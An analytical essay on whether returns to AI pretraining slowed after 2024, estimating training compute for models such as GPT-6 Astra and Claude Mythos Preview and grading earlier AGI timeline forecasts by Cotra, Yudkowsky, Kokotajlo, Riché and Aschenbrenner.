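The explanation begins with reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024 and learn, mostly through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Until then, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. With the new methods, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI gives the example of a hypothetical developer that spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training.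 If it spent the $2 million on the new kind of post-training, it could get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reasoning training takes many experiments, which run more slowly on a bigger model, and it needs specially designed problems that take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023.

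The saving could not keep growing for long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that pace, the $2 million in the example becomes $200 million after eight months, which equals the original pretraining budget. After that, scaling up reasoning training is as expensive as scaling up pretraining used to be. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected such growth to last not much more than another year.

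In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, from OpenAI and other companies, used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs would have multiplied compute by 56. The two figures are compatible because the largest models were no longer the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals. Transformer notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. So training compute did grow more slowly, as Ord says, for the models that people most wanted to use.

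That slowdown may have happened because bigger models weren't worth the money, or because companies didn't have enough chips. In the same article, You argues for the second explanation. He estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the size that would have kept GPT-5 on the old trend, needs at least 200,000 and probably more. The company would have had to commit around half its chips for three months while still serving its users and running experiments. The shortage may have been worse than he thought, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024 at the equivalent of only 386,000 H100s.

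According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), GPT-5 was a major leap over GPT-4 on benchmarks, as GPT-4 had been over the generation before it. Epoch AI attributes the disappointment with GPT-5 to the pace of releases, because customers had already seen most of the improvement in models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### The forecast about GPT-6

If a chip shortage was the obstacle, OpenAI should have returned to bigger training runs once it had more chips, whereas if bigger runs were no longer worthwhile, it should have used the new chips for something else. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It said that a shortage of good pretraining data, or of the practice environments in which models do reinforcement learning, could prove this prediction wrong. It also acknowledged that training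 compute is hard to define. When a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, for example, it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said the model came from its largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, said the chips were for pretraining, according to 吕 (2026) in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If those statements are accurate, Epoch AI's forecast came true.

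OpenAI did not disclose a FLOP figure or the length of the run, but given the hardware, the run is very unlikely to have been smaller than GPT-4.5's. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying the chips were Grace Blackwells. Each does about 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100, so 100,000 of them would match even the highest estimate for GPT-4.5 in 66 days.

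By the same arithmetic, a 100-day run at 40 percent of peak speed would put Astra at about 9×10^26 FLOP, some 41 times GPT-4's total. GPT-4 was three and a half years old by then, so the training compute of OpenAI's flagship models had grown a little under threefold a year on average. If Astra was trained with less precise numbers, which let a chip do about twice as many operations a second, the growth rate would be about 3.5-fold a year. Both rates depend on a guess about the length of the run. OpenAI seems to have returned to scaling pretraining, but more slowly than the fivefold yearly growth of the field's largest runs since 2020.

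How much the extra compute achieved is harder to say. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of many tests) | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
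| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific work at a command line) | 22.4% | 64.6% |

Critics could cite the top row as evidence of a plateau, and proponents could cite the bottom row as evidence of a leap. GPQA is little help in settling this because GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored close to the maximum. The composite index had room for improvement, and there Astra gained 0.3 points but stayed behind Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had already released and which scored 65.7.

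People outside OpenAI also can't credit the gains to pretraining, because the company changed several things at once. It attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". To isolate the value of a bigger pretraining run, OpenAI would have to give the same post-training to a small pretrained model and a large one and publish both sets of scores. Astra does show that a company with a great deal of private evidence about returns still thought its largest run was worth paying for. That counts against the claim that developers should put all their money elsewhere.

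### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Five months before Astra, Anthropic had reported a sudden acceleration. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company released it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a graph of model scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging from the graph, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in early February and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. At the earlier rate, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

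To measure the change of pace, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores of its record-setting models, one up to a chosen model (the breakpoint) and one from that model onwards. It then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried three breakpoints, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. These two gave the extremes:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
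|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher ratio is fragile because, with the break at Opus 4.6, the later line has only two models on it, and its slope depends as much on when they were announced as on their scores. If Anthropic had announced the newer model two months later, the eight-point gain would have worked out at 24 points a year, about one and a half times the old rate. The newer model's score is also uncertain because Anthropic had few tests hard enough to challenge it. Anthropic says a different but reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the jump look larger or smaller. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation, and the scores aren't comparable with those on Epoch AI's public index.

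Anthropic does not say how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed about 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, based on Anthropic's overall supply of chips. He expected that bigger or better pretraining accounted for much of the improvement. If he is right, Mythos Preview is the best evidence from this period that such pretraining still improved models. But nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed his compute estimate.

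Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It was investigating a different question, whether AI had begun to speed up AI research, and concluded that it mostly had not. The people responsible for the advances told the company they had made them without much help from the weaker models available at the time. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI help, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since research also needs compute for experiments. When the company looked into early reports of major discoveries by the model, several proved less significant than first described.

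Anthropic concedes that the interviews are its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. "Human research" rules out an intelligence explosion as the cause of the jump, but it could mean a better way to pretrain, a better way to post-train or a design that made a much larger run possible. The phrase therefore does not settle whether scaling up pretraining had started to work again.

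Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored on the trend line that the company's models had followed before Mythos Preview. This result does little to show whether Mythos Preview's jump was a fluke or came from its size. Leaked material had described Mythos as the first of a new class of models larger than Opus, and a smaller model should score on the old line under either explanation.

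### Compute and capability at the end of 2026

Companies disclose so little that most figures for recent training runs are reconstructions:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Epoch AI, which rates the estimate high-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2 to 5.7×10^26 | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of hardware and training time |
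| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5×10^26 | Epoch AI, which rates the estimate speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (limited) | 10^27 | Greenblatt's guess from Anthropic's chip supply |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9×10^26 | Calculated from the number of chips, assuming a 100-day run |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the fivefold yearly growth on Epoch AI's dashboard. The largest run with a published estimate grew from 4.6×10^26 FLOP in February 2025 to 5×10^26 that July with Grok 4, which still held the record in November 2026. At fivefold a year, the record should have passed 4×10^27 by then. Some of the shortfall is due to missing information, since Astra and perhaps Mythos Preview were larger than Grok 4. But if the rough figures for those two are close to right, they were only about twice as large as Grok 4, and the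 largest runs have grown much more slowly since early 2025 than the long-run average. An unannounced run several times the size of Astra would overturn that conclusion.

Total compute kept growing quickly. In its work on chip users, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, rising about 17 times in two years. This estimate is better supported than most because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computers, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. In 2025, the company split its compute about equally between serving users and research, which includes experiments as well as final training runs. The compute behind each new model can therefore grow quickly even if the size of single runs grows more slowly.

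Spending on compute has not fallen either. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending was growing fourfold a year. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. So the last item on Lang's list, in which companies find nothing good enough to justify the next round of clusters, has not happened. Epoch AI's chip sales figures do show one sign of a slowdown. The computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023.

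Capability did not slow along with pretraining. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

The scores of individual models show the same steadiness. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A line rising from GPT-5 at 14 points a year would have reached 162 by then. Two months after Mythos Preview, the best model on the public index was therefore almost exactly on trend, with no sign of a plateau or a lasting acceleration. In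 mid-November the top two were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the September model. Epoch AI had changed its statistical method earlier that month, and scores can shift whenever it refits the index, so the November scores shouldn't be compared directly with June's.

This record is hard to reconcile with the claim that no kind of model gains from a scale-up, since reasoning models improved quickly while developers were multiplying the compute used to train them. It fits Ord's narrower claim much better. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, less than half the overall rate. That figure is the closest available proxy for the progress pretraining alone would have produced. It probably understates that progress, because the leading companies put their best work into reasoning models after 2024.

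## What proponents had predicted in writing before the slowdown

Critics suspect that proponents began to count gains from reasoning training only after pretraining fell short of their expectations. Five forecasts written before November 2024 make it possible to check this. The forecasters all took powerful AI seriously, but they disagreed about whether its arrival can be predicted from growth in compute.

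### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the most thorough attempt to use compute to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. Transformative AI would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra was then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

If growth is constant, the core of her calculation reduces to one formula:

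years until TAI = log(R/C) / log(g)

R is the compute that developers would need to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. C is the compute used in the largest training runs of 2020, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware, so a method that halves the FLOP needed for a result doubles the effective compute. It grows when developers spend more, chips get cheaper or algorithms improve.

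Nobody knew R, so Cotra based her guesses on biology, and these are the "anchors" of the title. For several of them, she started from the computing power of a human brain and estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network on that scale. The answer depended on whether the network had to learn tasks that play out over seconds or over years. The highest anchor was the total computation in all the animal brains in evolutionary history. Epoch AI explains that Cotra spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

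The resulting forecast, as Alexander (2022) reports it in *Biological Anchors*, was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. When Cotra announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

R covered all the compute in a training run, whatever the training consisted of, so her forecast did not depend on pretraining in particular. It did require training compute to keep growing and to keep making models more capable. She left about a fifth of the probability for the years after 2100, so reaching any date this century without the predicted AI would not refute the forecast outright. However, its inputs could be proved wrong much sooner, and one of them was.

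The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a report card that John Crox had compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. She came fairly close on spending and chip prices. Most of the gap came from algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to grow 30 percent a year but which tripled each year.

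Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model, fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark more easily than to transformative AI. Even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. Alexander argues this is because AlexNet's task had become easy and the best improvements had already been made, while researchers at the frontier had many more left to find.

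Mistakes in g matter because they compound. If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, getting there takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than 22 years away partly because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. When Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

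Alexander calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late. He is comparing an old forecast with newer ones, so that verdict could still change. The failure of the input is more certain. Cotra's error made powerful AI look further away than it now does, which is an unlikely mistake for someone determined to read every trend as danger.

A reader of the review suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance, and that she would have adjusted other inputs to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one usable study of algorithmic progress and that nearly everything else in the model had held up. The reader answered that Cotra had made about five changes when she shortened her forecast in 2022, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. So the model left plenty of room for judgement. But Cotra had published her inputs, so a stranger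 could rerun the calculation five years later with better numbers, which few forecasts about AI allow.

### Yudkowsky's attack on dating by compute

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole method worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing with a series of forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach 10 trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow.

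Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available compute follows a steady trend, and the date can't be predicted without knowing both of the others. He thought comparisons with biology made such forecasts even less reliable. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, so the brain's computing power is no better a guide to the date.

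Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had explicitly declined to make. Her model gave very wide ranges, and Karnofsky treated it as one input among several.

Yudkowsky predicted only that AGI would arrive eventually, the kind of open-ended claim that Popper called unfalsifiable. He wrote that people almost never get the timing of an invention right until it is about two years away. He came closer to giving a date in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Alexander describes as even odds on 2030 and not totally serious.

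Yudkowsky's testable criticism was that knowledge accumulates, so an estimate of the compute needed with today's methods will probably turn out too high. Cotra's errors should therefore have tended to make her dates too late, and the most important one did. He was less accurate on the details. He expected some new paradigm to upset the calculation, but Alexander judges that none had appeared by early 2026. Algorithmic progress had turned out to be measurable after all, as a multiple of compute. Yudkowsky also doubted that "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into specialised parts, would succeed, but leading companies later adopted it.

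Yudkowsky had rejected using compute to predict dates in 2021, so he was not retreating when he stayed worried after pretraining disappointed people in 2024. But he also named no date that a slowdown could prove wrong. The accusation that proponents never made a prediction that could fail is therefore largely fair in his case on the question of pace.

### Kokotajlo's history of the future

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, did attach years to his predictions. In *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he imagined each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, asking what would most plausibly follow from the year before. He published it in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's release.

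He predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. Companies would spend their money on fine-tuning and on distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and the largest training run would use about 5×10^25 FLOP. By 2025, making models bigger would be "not what's cool anymore". Developers would instead let models run longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where models write notes to themselves and pass work to one another. He expected bigger models to return in 2026 and AI assistants to finally become useful that year.

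Three years before the pause in pretraining, Kokotajlo had already described such a pause followed by progress from another source. Critics now regard that kind of story as an excuse, but at least one prominent proponent did not invent it to explain away bad news.

The entry for 2024 was still wrong as worded. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 by November of that year, probably with between 2 and 11 times the compute that Kokotajlo allowed for. He agreed that companies had trained some bigger models when Collier (2026) raised the point in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He was closer to right about publicly released models, because GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 didn't come out until February 2025.

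He expected a pause because of cost. In his story, the models of 2023 already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips. He did not predict that larger models would stop improving, so his success is good evidence that he understood what developers would do next, but weak evidence about the returns to pretraining.

Other predictions in the scenario had mixed results. Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories, and he told Collier he had basically missed on this. He expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) adds that American chip export controls and AI that plays Diplomacy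 well both arrived in 2022, years earlier than in the scenario.

Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from his scenario, and he asked anyone who held this against him to produce their own scenario from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate. No single mistake can refute him under this standard, but it is a sensible one, since a likelihood ratio also compares a hypothesis with a rival. It is hard to apply, though, because very few people wrote rival scenarios. People also remember his partly because it did well, and a failed one would have attracted no interviews. He also gave no probabilities, and his scenario stops in 2026 without reaching AGI, so it gives no date for it.

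### Riché's forecast of a power shortage

In April 2024 Maxime Riché, an AI safety researcher, estimated a 33 percent chance that growth in the number of GPUs used for leading training runs would slow significantly right after GPT-5.

His argument was about electricity. He estimated that GPT-4 had needed 15,000 to 25,000 GPUs, drawing 15 to 25 megawatts. Ten times as many for GPT-5 would need around 250 megawatts, more than the largest data centre he could find. Another tenfold increase for GPT-6 would need 2.5 gigawatts, the output of two or three nuclear reactors. If building that capacity took four years, the number of GPUs could grow only about 1.8-fold a year.

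He then calculated the effect on overall progress. Software was becoming 1.7 times as efficient each year and hardware 1.3 times, and investment had been growing 2.8-fold a year before ChatGPT. Together, these made effective compute grow about 6.2-fold a year. If investment grew only 1.8-fold, the total fell to about 4. But if GPT-5 helped researchers enough to double the pace of software and hardware progress, the total would rise to about 8.8, higher than before the slowdown, even with a shortage of GPUs.

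Riché also listed what could prove him wrong. Developers might spread a training run over several data centres, GPT-5 might improve hardware or turn out smaller than he assumed, and competition might push companies to build faster. When commenters pointed out that Google had already trained Gemini across several data centres, he added a note that his claim was probably wrong.

GPT-5 did turn out smaller, but OpenAI followed it with its largest training run yet, so the slowdown did not come at the point he had predicted. But the number of GPUs has grown at about the rate he feared. If his figure for GPT-4 is right, and OpenAI used 100,000 or more GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, the number has grown at least 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year since GPT-4. He also correctly predicted that developers would turn to software and to giving models more time to think.

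Riché wrote "hopefully" before several of his reasons for thinking that GPT-5 would be unable to improve itself. He was worried about fast progress and would have welcomed a slowdown, as the rule about opposite observations requires.

### Aschenbrenner's count of the orders of magnitude

Two months later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, made the boldest of the five forecasts in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The 165-page essay became one of the most widely read arguments for expecting AGI soon.

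He measured progress in orders of magnitude and divided it into three sources. Training compute was growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. Algorithms were becoming more efficient at the same rate. The remaining gains came from "unhobbling", his word for removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. He compared the years ahead with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student:

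| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Orders of magnitude, GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute (sum of the two) | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

Two rates of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year add up to only four orders of magnitude over the four years he named. His best guess of five makes more sense because the end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release. He argued that another jump of that size would probably produce models that outperform experts with doctorates. He therefore called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", defining AGI as an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

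This forecast relied only partly on pretraining. Aschenbrenner thought that algorithms and unhobbling together might account for most of the gains. He was especially hopeful about letting models think for longer. In 2024 a model could productively use a few hundred tokens on a problem, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. He compared a few million tokens to several months. A researcher had found that in the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute for thinking could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more compute for thinking would be equivalent to about three of pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to make this longer thinking possible.

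OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. That was an impressive successful prediction, but it may be weak evidence for the power of extrapolating trends, because Aschenbrenner may have heard well-informed gossip in San Francisco that spring. He wrote that he used only public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

He warned that companies could run short of training text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and one large public collection of web text shrank to about 30 trillion once its compilers removed the duplicates. Developers can reuse text, but the gains fall almost to nothing after about 16 passes. He wrote that without a new approach, companies would hit a plateau however much they invested. He saw "a very real chance things stall out", though he guessed that the companies would find a way round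 the problem. His explanation came five months before Bloomberg's report on disappointing models, which mentioned the same shortage.

He also explained how a long delay would change his mind. He argued that growth in effective compute would slow sharply after the early 2030s, because spending can't keep multiplying forever and chipmakers can specialise their chips for AI only once. If the current build-up did not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be decades away. On this view, each year without AGI counts against his prediction.

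The main prediction in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is hard to test because it calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" without giving a probability. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that AI was on course for AGI by 2027. If 2028 begins without AGI, that stronger claim will have been wrong, but the main prediction will not have been disproved.

His forecast for training compute has held up fairly well. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, compute would have grown to 15 times GPT-4's by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 with about 24 times. It would have reached 56 times by September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra is roughly estimated at 41 times. His forecast of how much the added compute would improve models was less accurate. He expected reliable improvement with each order of magnitude, but in 2025 the largest models were often no better than much smaller ones with good post-training.

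### The revenue forecast and the two scorecards

Aschenbrenner's most checkable forecast was about AI revenue. OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had doubled from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He assumed it would keep doubling every six months and reach $10 billion by early 2025. "Very naively" extending this trend, he suggested that a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI in mid-2026.

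The date was too early even by his own method. Going from $2 billion to $100 billion takes 5.6 doublings, or 34 months at six months each, which gives a date of December 2026.

Two people published scorecards of the essay in 2026. In March Jamie Harris asked Anthropic's Claude to compare its main claims with the best available evidence, and had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. Revenue was the clearest miss in the comparison, at about $60 billion by the most generous figure. A commenter objected that being wrong by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially with the deadline months away, and Harris softened the wording.

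A second scorecard followed at the essay's two-year mark. Its author, who also had help from Claude, graded each claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, and said in advance what evidence would change each grade:

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year | On track |
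| Investment accelerates towards trillion-dollar scale | On track, and ahead of forecast |
| Open-source models fade | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The grade for open-source models would return to "open" if they fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. The grade for effective compute relied on a June 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle. He found the pace roughly right, but individual models were up to half an order of magnitude off the line, a generous margin equal to a year's growth in training compute.

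The table omits revenue. The second author noted that revenue was well behind the forecast but did not grade that prediction, so the tally of one wrong prediction makes Aschenbrenner's record look better than it is.

Later figures put Anthropic closer to the target but still short of it. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The company was therefore at roughly half to two-thirds of the target at the deadline. By 31 October its run rate had reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cites Anthropic's filing with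 the US financial regulator.

If revenue kept growing as it did from July to October, Anthropic would reach $100 billion in late January 2027, about half a year after Aschenbrenner's date and a month after the date his method implied. However, the filing includes a warning that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Anthropic is also not one of the technology giants Aschenbrenner had in mind. OpenAI had reached $40 billion by August, according to 凤凰网's *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026). The two companies together had therefore passed $100 billion by then, but Aschenbrenner had forecast that a single company would do so.

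The forecast was half a year late, which is a small error given that the leading company's run rate was $2 billion when it was made. This suggests that people found AI nearly as useful as Aschenbrenner expected, but it does not show that pretraining was responsible, since customers in 2026 were paying for models that had also had extensive post-training.

### What each author had staked

A fair test of these forecasts has to ask what weaker returns from pretraining should have done to each of them:

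| Author | What the author staked | Effect of weaker pretraining returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Probabilities by year, from growth in effective training compute | Later dates, unless other training makes up the loss |
| Yudkowsky | AGI eventually, with no date | None |
| Kokotajlo | A pause in model size, with progress from longer running | Little, since he expected progress from elsewhere |
| Riché | A one-in-three chance of slower growth in GPUs | Little, since he was forecasting a shortage of power |
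| Aschenbrenner | AGI plausibly by 2027, from compute, algorithms and unhobbling | Later dates, unless unhobbling makes up the loss |

None of the five made a forecast that depended on pretraining alone. Cotra's and Aschenbrenner's depended on it partly, because both needed extra training compute to keep producing capability. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner predicted total progress, and both expected much of it to come from letting models work for longer. Only Yudkowsky avoided giving a date as a matter of principle.

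At least two prominent proponents, Cotra and Aschenbrenner, had described something like reasoning models beforehand, so these models were a legitimate part of their forecasts. By their own calculations, the slowdown reported in November 2024 still gave both of them reason to move their dates back until it was clear how much of the loss reasoning models could make up. Their record doesn't clear the people Chau remembers from conferences, since writers who publish careful forecasts are unlikely to be typical of a movement.

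## How proponents changed their forecasts after the slowdown

Forecasters who had counted on pretraining had reason to expect AGI later when it disappointed, and sooner again if progress picked up. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, shortly before GPT-5 came out. It argues that scaling laws had persuaded many people to expect AGI soon, and that those who now thought pretraining was nearly exhausted had not lengthened their forecasts nearly enough. The author gave no figures and admitted to describing "a vibe".

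The argument relies on the rule that opposite results can't both raise the same probability. The author also claims that the two results should shift the probability by equal amounts, which is true only if they were equally likely beforehand. A stall should move the most confident believers much further than a success would, so the complaint is even stronger against them. The author did not expect anyone to return fully to the views they held before scaling took off, because reasoning models had worked better than expected and AI was by then closer to being able to do AI research.

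One commenter replied that GPT-4.5 was too small a step to show what much more compute would do. People had compared it with newer models that probably used about a third of its compute, so they were judging only a threefold increase. The largest training systems could do about 7×10^18 operations a second in 2022 and 10^20 in 2024. The commenter expected them to reach 1.2 to 2.5×10^22 between 2028 and 2030, a further increase of 120 to 250 times.

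The scaling law supports this reply as far as prediction error goes. With an exponent of 0.05, tripling compute cuts the reducible error by about 5 percent, while a 120-fold increase cuts it by about 21 percent. But if a threefold increase is too small for a failure to count against scaling, a success can't count in its favour either. The reply does at least give the size of a fair test and a rough date for it, so its author can't use the same excuse if the models of 2030 disappoint.

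Another commenter pointed out that pretraining only has to improve models until they can, after reinforcement learning, automate machine learning research. The post's author partly agreed, but still thought forecasts should change a lot. The size of the change depends on how far models are from that level of ability, and anyone who makes this reply without describing the level can claim after every stall that models have almost reached it. A third commenter doubted that post-training would scale as reliably as pretraining had, because reinforcement learning has often been unstable on complex tasks.

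### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

On 20 August 2025, less than two weeks after GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt supplied the kind of numbers that the LessWrong post lacked. In his post for Redwood Research, he gave his probabilities that AI would be capable of fully automating AI research and development (R&D):

| Full automation of AI R&D | At the start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
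| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

He had thought that much more reinforcement learning and some successful large training runs might bring METR's time horizon, measured at a 50 percent success rate, to eight hours by then. That didn't happen, although progress was still quick. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

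Greenblatt expected the length of tasks that models could complete to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, models would succeed at 80 percent of month-long tasks in about four years. He thought automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and automating the rest of AI R&D three to eighteen months after that. So on his central path, full automation would come in late 2030 at the earliest.

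He took the disappointing results of 2025 mostly as evidence that the shortest forecasts were wrong. His odds of full automation before 2029 fell by almost half, which means he treated that evidence as nearly twice as probable if full automation comes after the start of 2029 as if it comes before. With 2033 as the dividing date, the ratio was only about 1.2. He took ten percentage points away from the years before 2029 and moved five to the next four years and five to the years after that.

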